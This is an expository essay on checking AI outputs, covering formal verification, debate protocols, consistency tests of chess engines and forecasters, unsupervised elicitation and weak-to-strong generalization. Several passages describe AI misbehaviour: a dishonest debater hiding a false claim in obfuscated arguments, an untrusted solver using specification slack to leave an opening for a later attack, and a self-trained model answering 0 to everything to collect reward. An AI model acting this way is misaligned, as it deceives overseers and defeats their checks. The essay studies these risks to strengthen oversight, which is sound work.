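*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) gives the size of this trusted part for another project, in which AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. One such property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on a trusted part of about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the trusted part in 72 hours, but reading the proofs would take about two years without a break.

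### From the specification to the intention

If we could measure how far a program is from what people want, the distance would obey

$$\text{program to intention} \;\le\; \text{program to specification} \;+\; \text{specification to intention}.$$

If the trusted parts are correct, a valid proof makes the first term on the right zero, but it does not affect the second term. Nobody can compute a residual for the second term, because the specification is the only part of the intention that anyone has written down. Suppose the workshop can make only 2 tonnes of the first product, but someone typed 3 into the specification. The certificate for the plan $(3, 1)$ still passes every check, but the workshop cannot carry out the plan.

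Vaughan (2026) describes two such errors in security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. In an encoder for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers, the agent hard-coded a setting that was right only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof passed because the agent's formal specification contained the same mistake. In the other case, the agent swapped two fields in a formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof passed again, and the program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a standard implementation of SSH, before the first encrypted message failed. Developers needed ground truth from outside the proofs to find both errors. They found the first by comparing results with published answers and the second by running the code against OpenSSH.

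As proofs become easier to produce, people spend more of their time on specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs and became the main human bottleneck. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them easily. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same shift across their field.

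The trusted parts can fail as well. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library, whose developers it has criticized, that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal layer. In Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), security researchers forged a certificate for a false claim by exploiting flaws in the program that the certificate relied on. Another company announced that it would verify the correctness of all of a product's core components. Gunton found that the work established strong properties for certain parts, and describes gaps that were found later.

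Bhargavan argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers should state what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. Keles wants people to name the verified properties instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". This takes almost no effort and would prevent much of the confusion, but it doesn't make the specification better match what the developers intended.

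Some specifications can be derived from something people already accept. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translating code from Rocq to Lean. A tool reads the original code and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write the specification by hand. This works because the original defines what the translation should do, but any mistakes in the original carry over.

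### Checking a claim by asking questions

All the certificates so far are documents that the checker reads from start to finish. In an interactive proof, the checker instead asks the prover a series of unpredictable questions.

Suppose Alice says that two brands of cola taste different, and Bob, who can't taste any difference, wants to check. He tosses a coin out of her sight to choose a brand, pours a glass and asks her which it is. If the two colas taste the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Bob never learns to tell the colas apart, and the test works only because Alice cannot see the coin.

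Complexity theorists have proved that a limited checker, by interacting with a powerful enough prover, can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems are believed to include some that have no short written proofs.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites research since 2021 that applies such proofs to the outputs of machine learning models. A self-proving model learns to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is correct. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, for example, it could return 6 and the equation $6 = 3 \times 30 - 84$. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide $3 \times 30 - 84$, which equals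 6, so no common divisor can be greater than 6.

The checker's guarantee holds for every input, however badly the model has learned. Training determines only how often the checker accepts the model's output. On an unfamiliar input, the checker will usually reject a poorly trained model's output, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. But someone has to design a checker for the task. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open questions about which problems allow such guarantees and how well those problems correspond to real uses.

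### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Most questions people ask have no formal specification to check an answer against, so debate uses human judgment instead. Two models argue opposite sides, narrowing the dispute until a person can settle the rest, and training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change. One model defends the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without having read the change.

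If Alice and Bob disagree about a calculation of a million steps, she can state the result at the halfway point, and he can say which half contains the mistake. Twenty such rounds narrow the dispute to one step. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the original 2018 proposal proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder questions this way, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

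A developer who relies on debate must also defend other assumptions. UK AISI's alignment research agenda lists four: that training has taught the models to play the game well, that good play rewards correct answers, that the models will behave similarly after deployment, and that being correct most of the time is enough.

The obfuscated-arguments problem undermines the second assumption. Suppose a dishonest Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides her claim into 1,000 subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Bob knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the rules require him to name the false subclaim. No published method can find the factors in a reasonable time on today's computers, so he has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A judge could run the fast test in this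 case, but most disputes have no such test. Obfuscated arguments had already emerged in experiments in 2020.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed the narrowing. The debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, with every step explained. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but for a large code change the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

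Prover-estimator debate, which they proposed in 2025, keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The remaining 0.1 percent chances add up to 100 percent, so his estimates are consistent with Alice's conclusion being certainly false. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot reliably find a probability to dispute.

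With this method, Alice loses even when she is right. If the number is prime, each of Bob's probabilities is off by only 0.001, which is too small an error for her to win. The argument amplifies errors of 0.001 in the subclaims into an error of 1 in the conclusion. This factor of 1,000 acts like the condition number of a matrix. With ten subclaims, the factor would be at most 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist. To show that a number is prime, she could use one of the short primality proofs that number theorists know how to construct. For a code change, she could supply enough tests that her argument does not depend on any single one.

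Under these conditions, an honest prover can always win. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable, so instability leads the method to reject true claims but not to accept false ones. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error.

The theorem leaves several practical difficulties. UK AISI notes that the estimator needs some factor more computing power than the prover, and that the proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find this estimator. Most real arguments also have at least one unstable point, such as the initial interpretation of the question. Evidence can look redundant when it all comes from one source, and human judges tend to share biases. If people are reliably wrong about some kind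 of question, a dishonest prover can steer the debate towards it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with language models in which debate showed some signs of making judges more accurate. Those experiments used standard datasets with known answers.

The guarantees also hold only on average over the training questions, so they cannot rule out a disastrous answer to one important question. UK AISI warns that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

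### Certifying one answer or every input

The certificates for the duality gap and the greatest common divisor each cover a single answer. They work with any solver, including one whose code is secret, and they still work if the solver is replaced. But the user discovers a failure only when an answer arrives without a valid certificate, which is inconvenient in a workshop but dangerous in an autopilot that has no fallback.

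Anthropic's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes in advance. To write them, the team needed the compiled code and a model of the machine, and whenever the code changes, it has to recheck the proofs and repair any that fail. One can combine the two approaches by proving once that a checker is correct for all inputs, then using it on each answer from an unproven solver. Proving comparable statements about a large neural network is far harder, so some researchers are looking for machine-checkable heuristic arguments that are weaker than proofs.

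In Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out in 2024, people would write a mathematical model of a physical system, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen to it. An untrusted AI would then search for a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification within the model. Operators would use the controller only if a small checker accepted the proof, so nobody would have to prove anything about the AI itself.

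For software, the work on Signal and the 123 libraries has largely settled the doubt, reasonable in 2024, about whether AI could write proofs on the necessary scale. The remaining objections are about the model and the specification. Engineers design a processor to follow a written manual, and a proof can use the same rules. Nobody has a comparable manual for a hospital or a financial market, and the designers of the Sleipner platform did not even have a correct rule for the strength of a concrete wall. Keles doubts that some requirements have a formal version. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. There are guidelines and tastes for designing a seat, but no formula.

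UK AISI has chosen a less demanding goal, partly because it thinks full formal verification may be too hard. It wants proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if the process has enough data, computing power and other resources, along with evidence that real training behaves as the proofs assume.

An untrusted solver is a problem even when the specification is accurate, because most specifications permit many answers and a proof shows only that the chosen answer is one of them. If the workshop accepts any plan within 3 of the best profit, the solver can choose $(2, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ or many others. A model that writes software has far more choice, and could use it to leave an opening for a later attack. UK AISI considers limiting the choice to solutions whose text gives a required value under a fixed formula, but a model could get around this by rewording its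 preferred solution until the value matches.

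## Testing one model for logical consistency

A certificate depends on a specification that determines whether an answer is acceptable. Nobody can write such a specification for a single election forecast or evaluation of a chess position, but people often know how the right answers to several questions relate to each other. For example, the probability that a candidate wins by at least 5 percent of the vote cannot exceed the probability that she wins by at least 1 percent.

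Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general rule. Let $P$ be a relation between inputs and $Q$ a relation between answers, both simple enough for a person to verify. A consistency check requires that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, \dots, y_n),$$

where $y_i$ is the unknown correct answer for input $x_i$. The tester finds inputs that satisfy $P$, collects the model's answers and sees whether they satisfy $Q$. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

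Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and the literature on it goes back to the 1990s. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a response to the "oracle problem", which is that checking an individual output can be difficult or take a lot of resources. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the shortest route between two towns can still check that a route planner gives the same distance in both directions, as long as there are no one-way streets.

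Some checks work even when people disagree about the right answer. Two judges may differ on whether a suspect should get bail but agree that a longer criminal record cannot help the suspect's case. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

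### How much error a violation proves

Suppose two inputs have the same correct answer $y$, and the model's answers $a$ and $b$ differ by $d$. Then

$$|a - y| + |b - y| \;\ge\; |a - b| = d,$$

so at least one answer is wrong by $d/2$ or more. (The argument also works if $a$ and $b$ are two different models' answers to the same question.)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The true probabilities add up to 1 and the forecasts to 1.3, so the two errors add up to 0.3 and at least one forecast is off by 0.15 or more. If a model forecasts $n$ outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and the sum of its probabilities differs from 1 by $s$, at least one of them is off by $s/n$ or more.

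It is not obvious what the "true probability" of a one-off event is, but the Brier score can show that inconsistent forecasts are worse without relying on that idea. The score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, replacing these with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two squared differences from 0.45 to 0.405 if the event occurs, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The improvement is 0.045 either way, which is the squared distance from the original pair of forecasts to the nearest consistent pair. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, as does Prager and Synge's identity. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves more generally that for every inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set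 scores better whatever happens.

Each check produces a residual, which is the amount by which the answers miss the required relation. This residual gives a lower bound on the error, as a single test function does for the stretched string.

### A chess engine that disagrees with itself

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that searches possible continuations and then rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Chess suited the test because engines already played far better than people, who often can't judge an engine's evaluation of a single position even though they can see who won the game.

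Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position that has no pawns and no castling rights. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random, with the same four pieces for each player, and compared Leela's evaluations across seven rotations and reflections. The largest difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2 percent of positions and 0.5 in 0.09 percent, about 180 positions. In each of those, at least one evaluation was wrong by more than 0.25, an eighth of the scale.

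Positions without pawns are rare in master games. On 400,000 positions from a database of games, exchanging the two players' setups changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of them. But serious failures occurred there too. In one master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to 0 percent after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that altered positions to maximize the inconsistency. The share of positions with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01 to 0.09 percent, and a second run reached 0.2 percent, though the algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling. Random sampling estimates how often failures occur on positions like those sampled,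 and the genetic algorithm searches for the worst failures, but neither gives an upper bound on the inconsistency over all positions. Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent on every input is hard for most relations.

Later work suggests that some of these failures come from limited search. Hu and colleagues describe two studies of Stockfish, another leading engine. One found inconsistencies when it searched 10 half-moves ahead. The other reproduced them but found that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper.

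Hu and colleagues tested six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pawnless positions and their rotations. Even the best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 percent of the pairs. Many of the other pairs lacked two usable scores, often because the model declared a legal position illegal. Averaging over only the answered pairs would have hidden these missing scores, since for one model the average would have covered only 32 of the 500 pairs. On four other transformations, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate when judged against Stockfish.

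### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasting needs such checks because the outcome may be years away. The simplest is to ask a model separately for the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should add up to 1. The table combines results from Fluri and colleagues with those of two recent studies, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). The larger of the two errors must average at least half the reported gap between the sum and 1.

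| Model | Questions | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | World events | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | World events | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of its first word | Labels for texts | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it states | Labels for texts | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| Jev | Labels for texts | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 with web search | Markets and public data | 0.22 (root mean square) | 0.11 |

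The questions differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text. The two Qwen rows come from the same model and show how much the results depend on how the probability is extracted. With the first method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

More capable models do better on some versions of the test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly. Yet the forecaster that Yuan and colleagues built on GPT-5.1 was often inconsistent, perhaps because it searched the web and reasoned separately for each question. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, its probabilities should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 0.47 (root mean square).

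An inconsistency score can also serve as an error indicator. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts against ten rules of probability. It measures each violation by the score gain that someone correcting the forecasts could guarantee in advance, which puts all ten rules on the same scale. Across forecasters, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites. Violations of the negation rule correlated at 0.60 on those questions but at −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more accurate and more consistent, so it may not hold if only consistency improves.

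They tried this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's answers to fit a chosen rule better. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on the others. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they asked GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

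Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts and scored them against what happened:

| Method | Change in violations | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model on past outcomes and consistency | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

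The second method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some violations. It also used the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning its improvement fell to 2.7 percent.

An example from their paper shows why moving to the nearest consistent forecasts helps so little. A model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The nearest consistent pair is 45 and 45. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30, the change reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but it also makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. Someone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

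### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. A chess engine that rates every position 0 passes all the checks applied to Leela. More informative answers can be just as consistent but less accurate. If the true probability of rain is 0.99, a model that gives rain 0.01 and no rain 0.99 passes the negation check with an error of 0.98.

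The negation check gives one equation, $p + q = 1$, for two unknowns. If one forecast is too high by 0.3 and the other too low by 0.3, the errors cancel and the residual is zero. No finite stability constant can therefore bound the error by the residual, as with a matrix that has no inverse. The Bellman equation also relates answers for different states to each other, but only one value function satisfies it because it includes rewards and a discount factor below 1. With neither rewards nor discounting, any constant value function would satisfy it.

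More checks of the same kind cannot fully solve the problem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains this limit with a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of forecasts satisfies every rule of probability if and only if some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world would produce it. Even passing every possible check would therefore show only that such an assignment exists. The assignment need not resemble the real world, and Andrews notes that it could be "terrible".

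Knowing some ground truth makes it possible to bound a forecast's error. If the user knows that a candidate has a 10 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent, her true chance of winning by at least 5 percent is between 0 and 10 percent. Any forecast in that range is off by at most 10 percentage points.

People can also be consistently wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent were correct on the test set, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

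### Searching a model's activations for truth

A language model may contain information it doesn't state, for example because it has learned to repeat a popular misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method intended to recover such information using consistency alone. It looks for a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text.

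For each question, the method creates two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself has less influence. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, training minimizes

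$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all questions. The first term is the negation check. The second rules out a probe that always returns 0.5. Neither term uses the right answers, although one still needs some outside information to decide which end of the scale means "true".

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them. For example, a probe could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ for the others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, but the probe would have no connection to truth. They also prove that any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers without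 changing the value of a symmetrical version of the loss.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple formula can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked a language model whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50 percent. Many probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

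A standard statistical method gave similar results by finding the direction in which the activations vary most, without any consistency condition. This suggests that the original method succeeded mainly because truth was a prominent feature in those datasets.

### Labels from the model's own judgments

Wen and colleagues add a second requirement to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score is

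$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, which helps it escape from a bad start.

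Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels reached 90.9 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 percent for models fine-tuned on the correct labels and 63 percent for contrast-consistent search. On the blog posts, they reached 79.7 percent, well above the human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

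The formal checks account for only part of this success, though they were essential when the model had to compare two responses. Without them, the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability, which draws on what the model learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the labels a model finds mutually predictable are the ones it can describe most briefly, so the search selects the labeling that is simplest for the pretrained model. This works well if the simplest labeling is also correct, but the score does not show whether it is.

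Wen and colleagues built a case in which their consistency-based method fails. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because the people responsible for a system may want something just as particular, and consistency among the model's judgments cannot reveal it.

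*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, including a variant of internal coherence maximization that takes less computation, on data less favorable to them. When prompts for math problems included a character's agreement with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. They were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people would choose these methods when they have no labels to test them with.

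### Training on the check

The most direct way to make a model consistent is to reward it for consistency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each math problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common one. With two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate test problems at first roughly doubled, about the same gain as from rewarding correct answers.

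On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the agreement reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received full reward.

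*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. Training therefore helps on problems where that answer is right and hurts on the others. It can still help overall, but researchers disagree about when. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the reward share a component across a batch of problems. Averaging over the batch during training tends to cancel unrelated errors but not a shared component.

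A consistency score gives only a lower bound on the error, unlike the upper bound that *Astral* uses as a training loss, so training on the score can reduce it to zero without reducing the error. After such training, a low score is much weaker evidence of accuracy, but any remaining violation still proves an error of at least half its size.

Outside information can limit the damage. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, using a small set of problems with known answers to find that point. Yuan and colleagues' most accurate forecaster learned from real outcomes as well as from consistency. A developer can also keep some consistency checks out of training. In the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, becoming more consistent on one rule did not reliably improve consistency on others, so checks on the other rules could still expose errors. These held-out checks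 also become less informative if the developer repeatedly picks the version of the model that passes them best.

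## Comparing two models with each other

Developers often use one AI model to check another's answers and take agreement as a sign that both are right. Numerical analysts similarly solve an equation on a coarse mesh and again on a finer one, then use the difference between the two solutions to estimate the coarse solution's error. Chamoin and Legoll list this among the standard methods, but note that it is reliable only if the finer solution is much closer to the exact solution.

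### When a finer solution can judge a coarse one

Let $e_c$ be the size of the coarse solution's error, $e_f$ the size of the fine solution's error and $d$ the distance between the two solutions. The user can compute only $d$. The saturation assumption is that the fine error is at most a fixed fraction of the coarse one:

$$e_f \le \beta\,e_c, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

The distance $d$ is at least $e_c - e_f$ and at most $e_c + e_f$. Replacing $e_f$ by its largest permitted value, $\beta e_c$, gives

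$$\frac{d}{1+\beta} \;\le\; e_c \;\le\; \frac{d}{1-\beta}.$$

If the solutions differ by $d = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the coarse error is between 0.067 and 0.2. If $\beta = 0.95$, it could be as large as 2.0, which is 20 times the difference. The fine solution, which the user will probably keep, has an error of at most $\beta d/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.1 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.9 for $\beta = 0.95$.

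These bounds have the same form as those for the Bellman residual, with $\beta$ in place of the discount factor. However, nobody chooses $\beta$ the way a developer chooses the discount factor.

For many equations, we can tighten the bounds if the fine mesh subdivides the coarse one and we measure errors in the energy norm. The exact solution and the two finite element solutions then form a right triangle, with $e_c^2 = e_f^2 + d^2$. *Adaptive Boundary Element Methods* (2014) uses this to show that the coarse error lies between $d$ and $d/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. With $d = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the upper bound falls from 2.0 to 0.32. For the uniformly loaded string with 10 and then 20 segments, $\beta$ is exactly 0.5 and $d$ is 0.025, so the upper bound equals the true error, 0.0289.

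Bank, Xu and Yserentant (2026) write in *An Analysis of the Saturation Assumption for Polynomial Interpolation* that the assumption is central to analyzing error estimates and mesh refinement. But it can fail. Suppose the load on the string is proportional to $\sin(40\pi x)$, which pushes it up and down 20 times along its length. On meshes of 10 and 20 equal segments, the pushes cancel around every mesh point, so both computed solutions are flat. Their difference is zero, even though the real string ripples. If the load were 1,000 times as strong, the ripples would be 1,000 times as high and the difference would still be zero.

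Dörfler and Nochetto (2000), in *Small data oscillation implies the saturation assumption*, compare approximations made of linear pieces with ones made of quadratic pieces. They prove that the saturation assumption holds if the load's fine-scale variation is small relative to the error, and that this condition is necessary. Carstensen, Gallistl and Gedicke (2015), in *Justification of the saturation assumption*, study mesh refinement in two dimensions. They prove the assumption, up to a term for the load's variation, for every mesh with more than one free value. The known exceptions are very coarse meshes, such as a square cut into four triangles by its diagonals, where one way of refining the mesh returns the same wrong solution. Part of their proof uses constants of unknown size, so they show that $\beta$ is below 1 but do not give its value.

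### Why AI models have no comparable theorem

The same bounds apply to two models that answer yes-or-no questions, where the errors are error rates and $d$ is the share of questions on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 4 percent of questions and $\beta = 0.5$, the weaker model's error rate is between 2.7 and 8 percent. If $\beta = 0.95$, the upper bound rises to 80 percent.

A developer could measure $\beta$ on a benchmark with known answers, but would have to assume that it is the same on questions nobody can answer. In numerical analysis, the theorems about $\beta$ depend on the equation and the load, both of which the engineer knows. Refining the mesh adds degrees of freedom without changing the equation. A larger language model, however, is trained on much the same text as a smaller one, including the same mistakes. If both have learned a popular misconception, they give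 the same wrong answer, and $\beta$ is 1 for that question.

### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

Researchers have proved a relation between disagreement and error in one setting, where a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On a variety of tasks, GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that had labeled its training data, but less accurate than when it was trained on correct labels.

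Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this can happen. Let $E_{\text{weak}}$ and $E_{\text{strong}}$ be the two models' average squared errors, and let the misfit $M$ be the average squared difference between the strong model's answers and the weak model's. Their theorem is

$$E_{\text{strong}} \;\le\; E_{\text{weak}} - M.$$

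Calculating the misfit requires no correct answers. The theorem places no conditions on the weak model, but several on the task and the strong model:

- The answers are numbers, and training minimizes the average squared difference from the weak labels.
- The strong model chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This is true if developers train only the last linear layer of a network.
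- Training finds the function in that set that fits the weak labels best over the whole distribution of inputs.
- The true function belongs to the set, a condition called realizability.

Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with true answers −2, 0 and 2. The weak model answers −1, 1 and 2. The strong model can learn only functions of the form $ax$, and the slope that best fits the weak labels is 1.5, so it answers −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The average squared error is 0.667 for the weak model and 0.167 for the strong model. The misfit between the two models is 0.5, which exactly equals the reduction in error. The strong model improved mainly because it could not reproduce the weak model's wrong answer of 1 at input 0.

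In the proof, each model's answers are a point, and the distance between two points is the root-mean-square difference between the answers. The strong model is the point in its set nearest to the weak model. Because the set is convex, the angle at the strong model between the lines to the weak model and to the truth is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the weak model to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

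The bound weakens when its assumptions hold only approximately. Charikar and colleagues add error terms for cases where the truth lies slightly outside the set or the strong model learns from a finite number of labels. The sampling terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the improvement was close to the misfit. They also tried using the theorem to choose among strong models trained by eight different weak models, by subtracting the misfit from each weak model's true error. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the strong model with the lowest result was the most accurate. But if the assumptions held exactly, each result would be an upper bound on the strong model's error, and all eight were 3 to 16 percent too low. The method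 also requires the weak model's true error, and someone with the labels to measure that could usually test the strong models directly.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. It measures misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and depends on their order. The method puts the strong model's probabilities first, the reverse of normal training. It also averages $k$ classifiers, because a single one usually does not satisfy the convexity condition. This adds an error term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

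On four language datasets and two image datasets, every strong model had a lower loss than its weak supervisor. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, so it was an overestimate of the benefit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that the strong models made substantial errors even after training on correct labels, which meant that realizability had failed. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best strong model, the misfit and the improvement matched more closely. This supports their explanation, but a developer who wants correct answers still has no guarantee.

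### Why a small disagreement doesn't mean a small error

The Prager–Synge identity, which gave a sharp bound for the string, also rests on a right triangle. In that triangle, the right angle is at the truth and the two errors are the legs. The user can compute the hypotenuse, which is at least as long as either error.

In weak-to-strong training, the right angle is at the strong model. The misfit and the strong model's error are the two shorter sides, and the weak model's error, which is unknown, is the hypotenuse. The misfit is therefore a lower bound on the weak model's error, but it puts no upper limit on the strong model's error, because that side can have any length.

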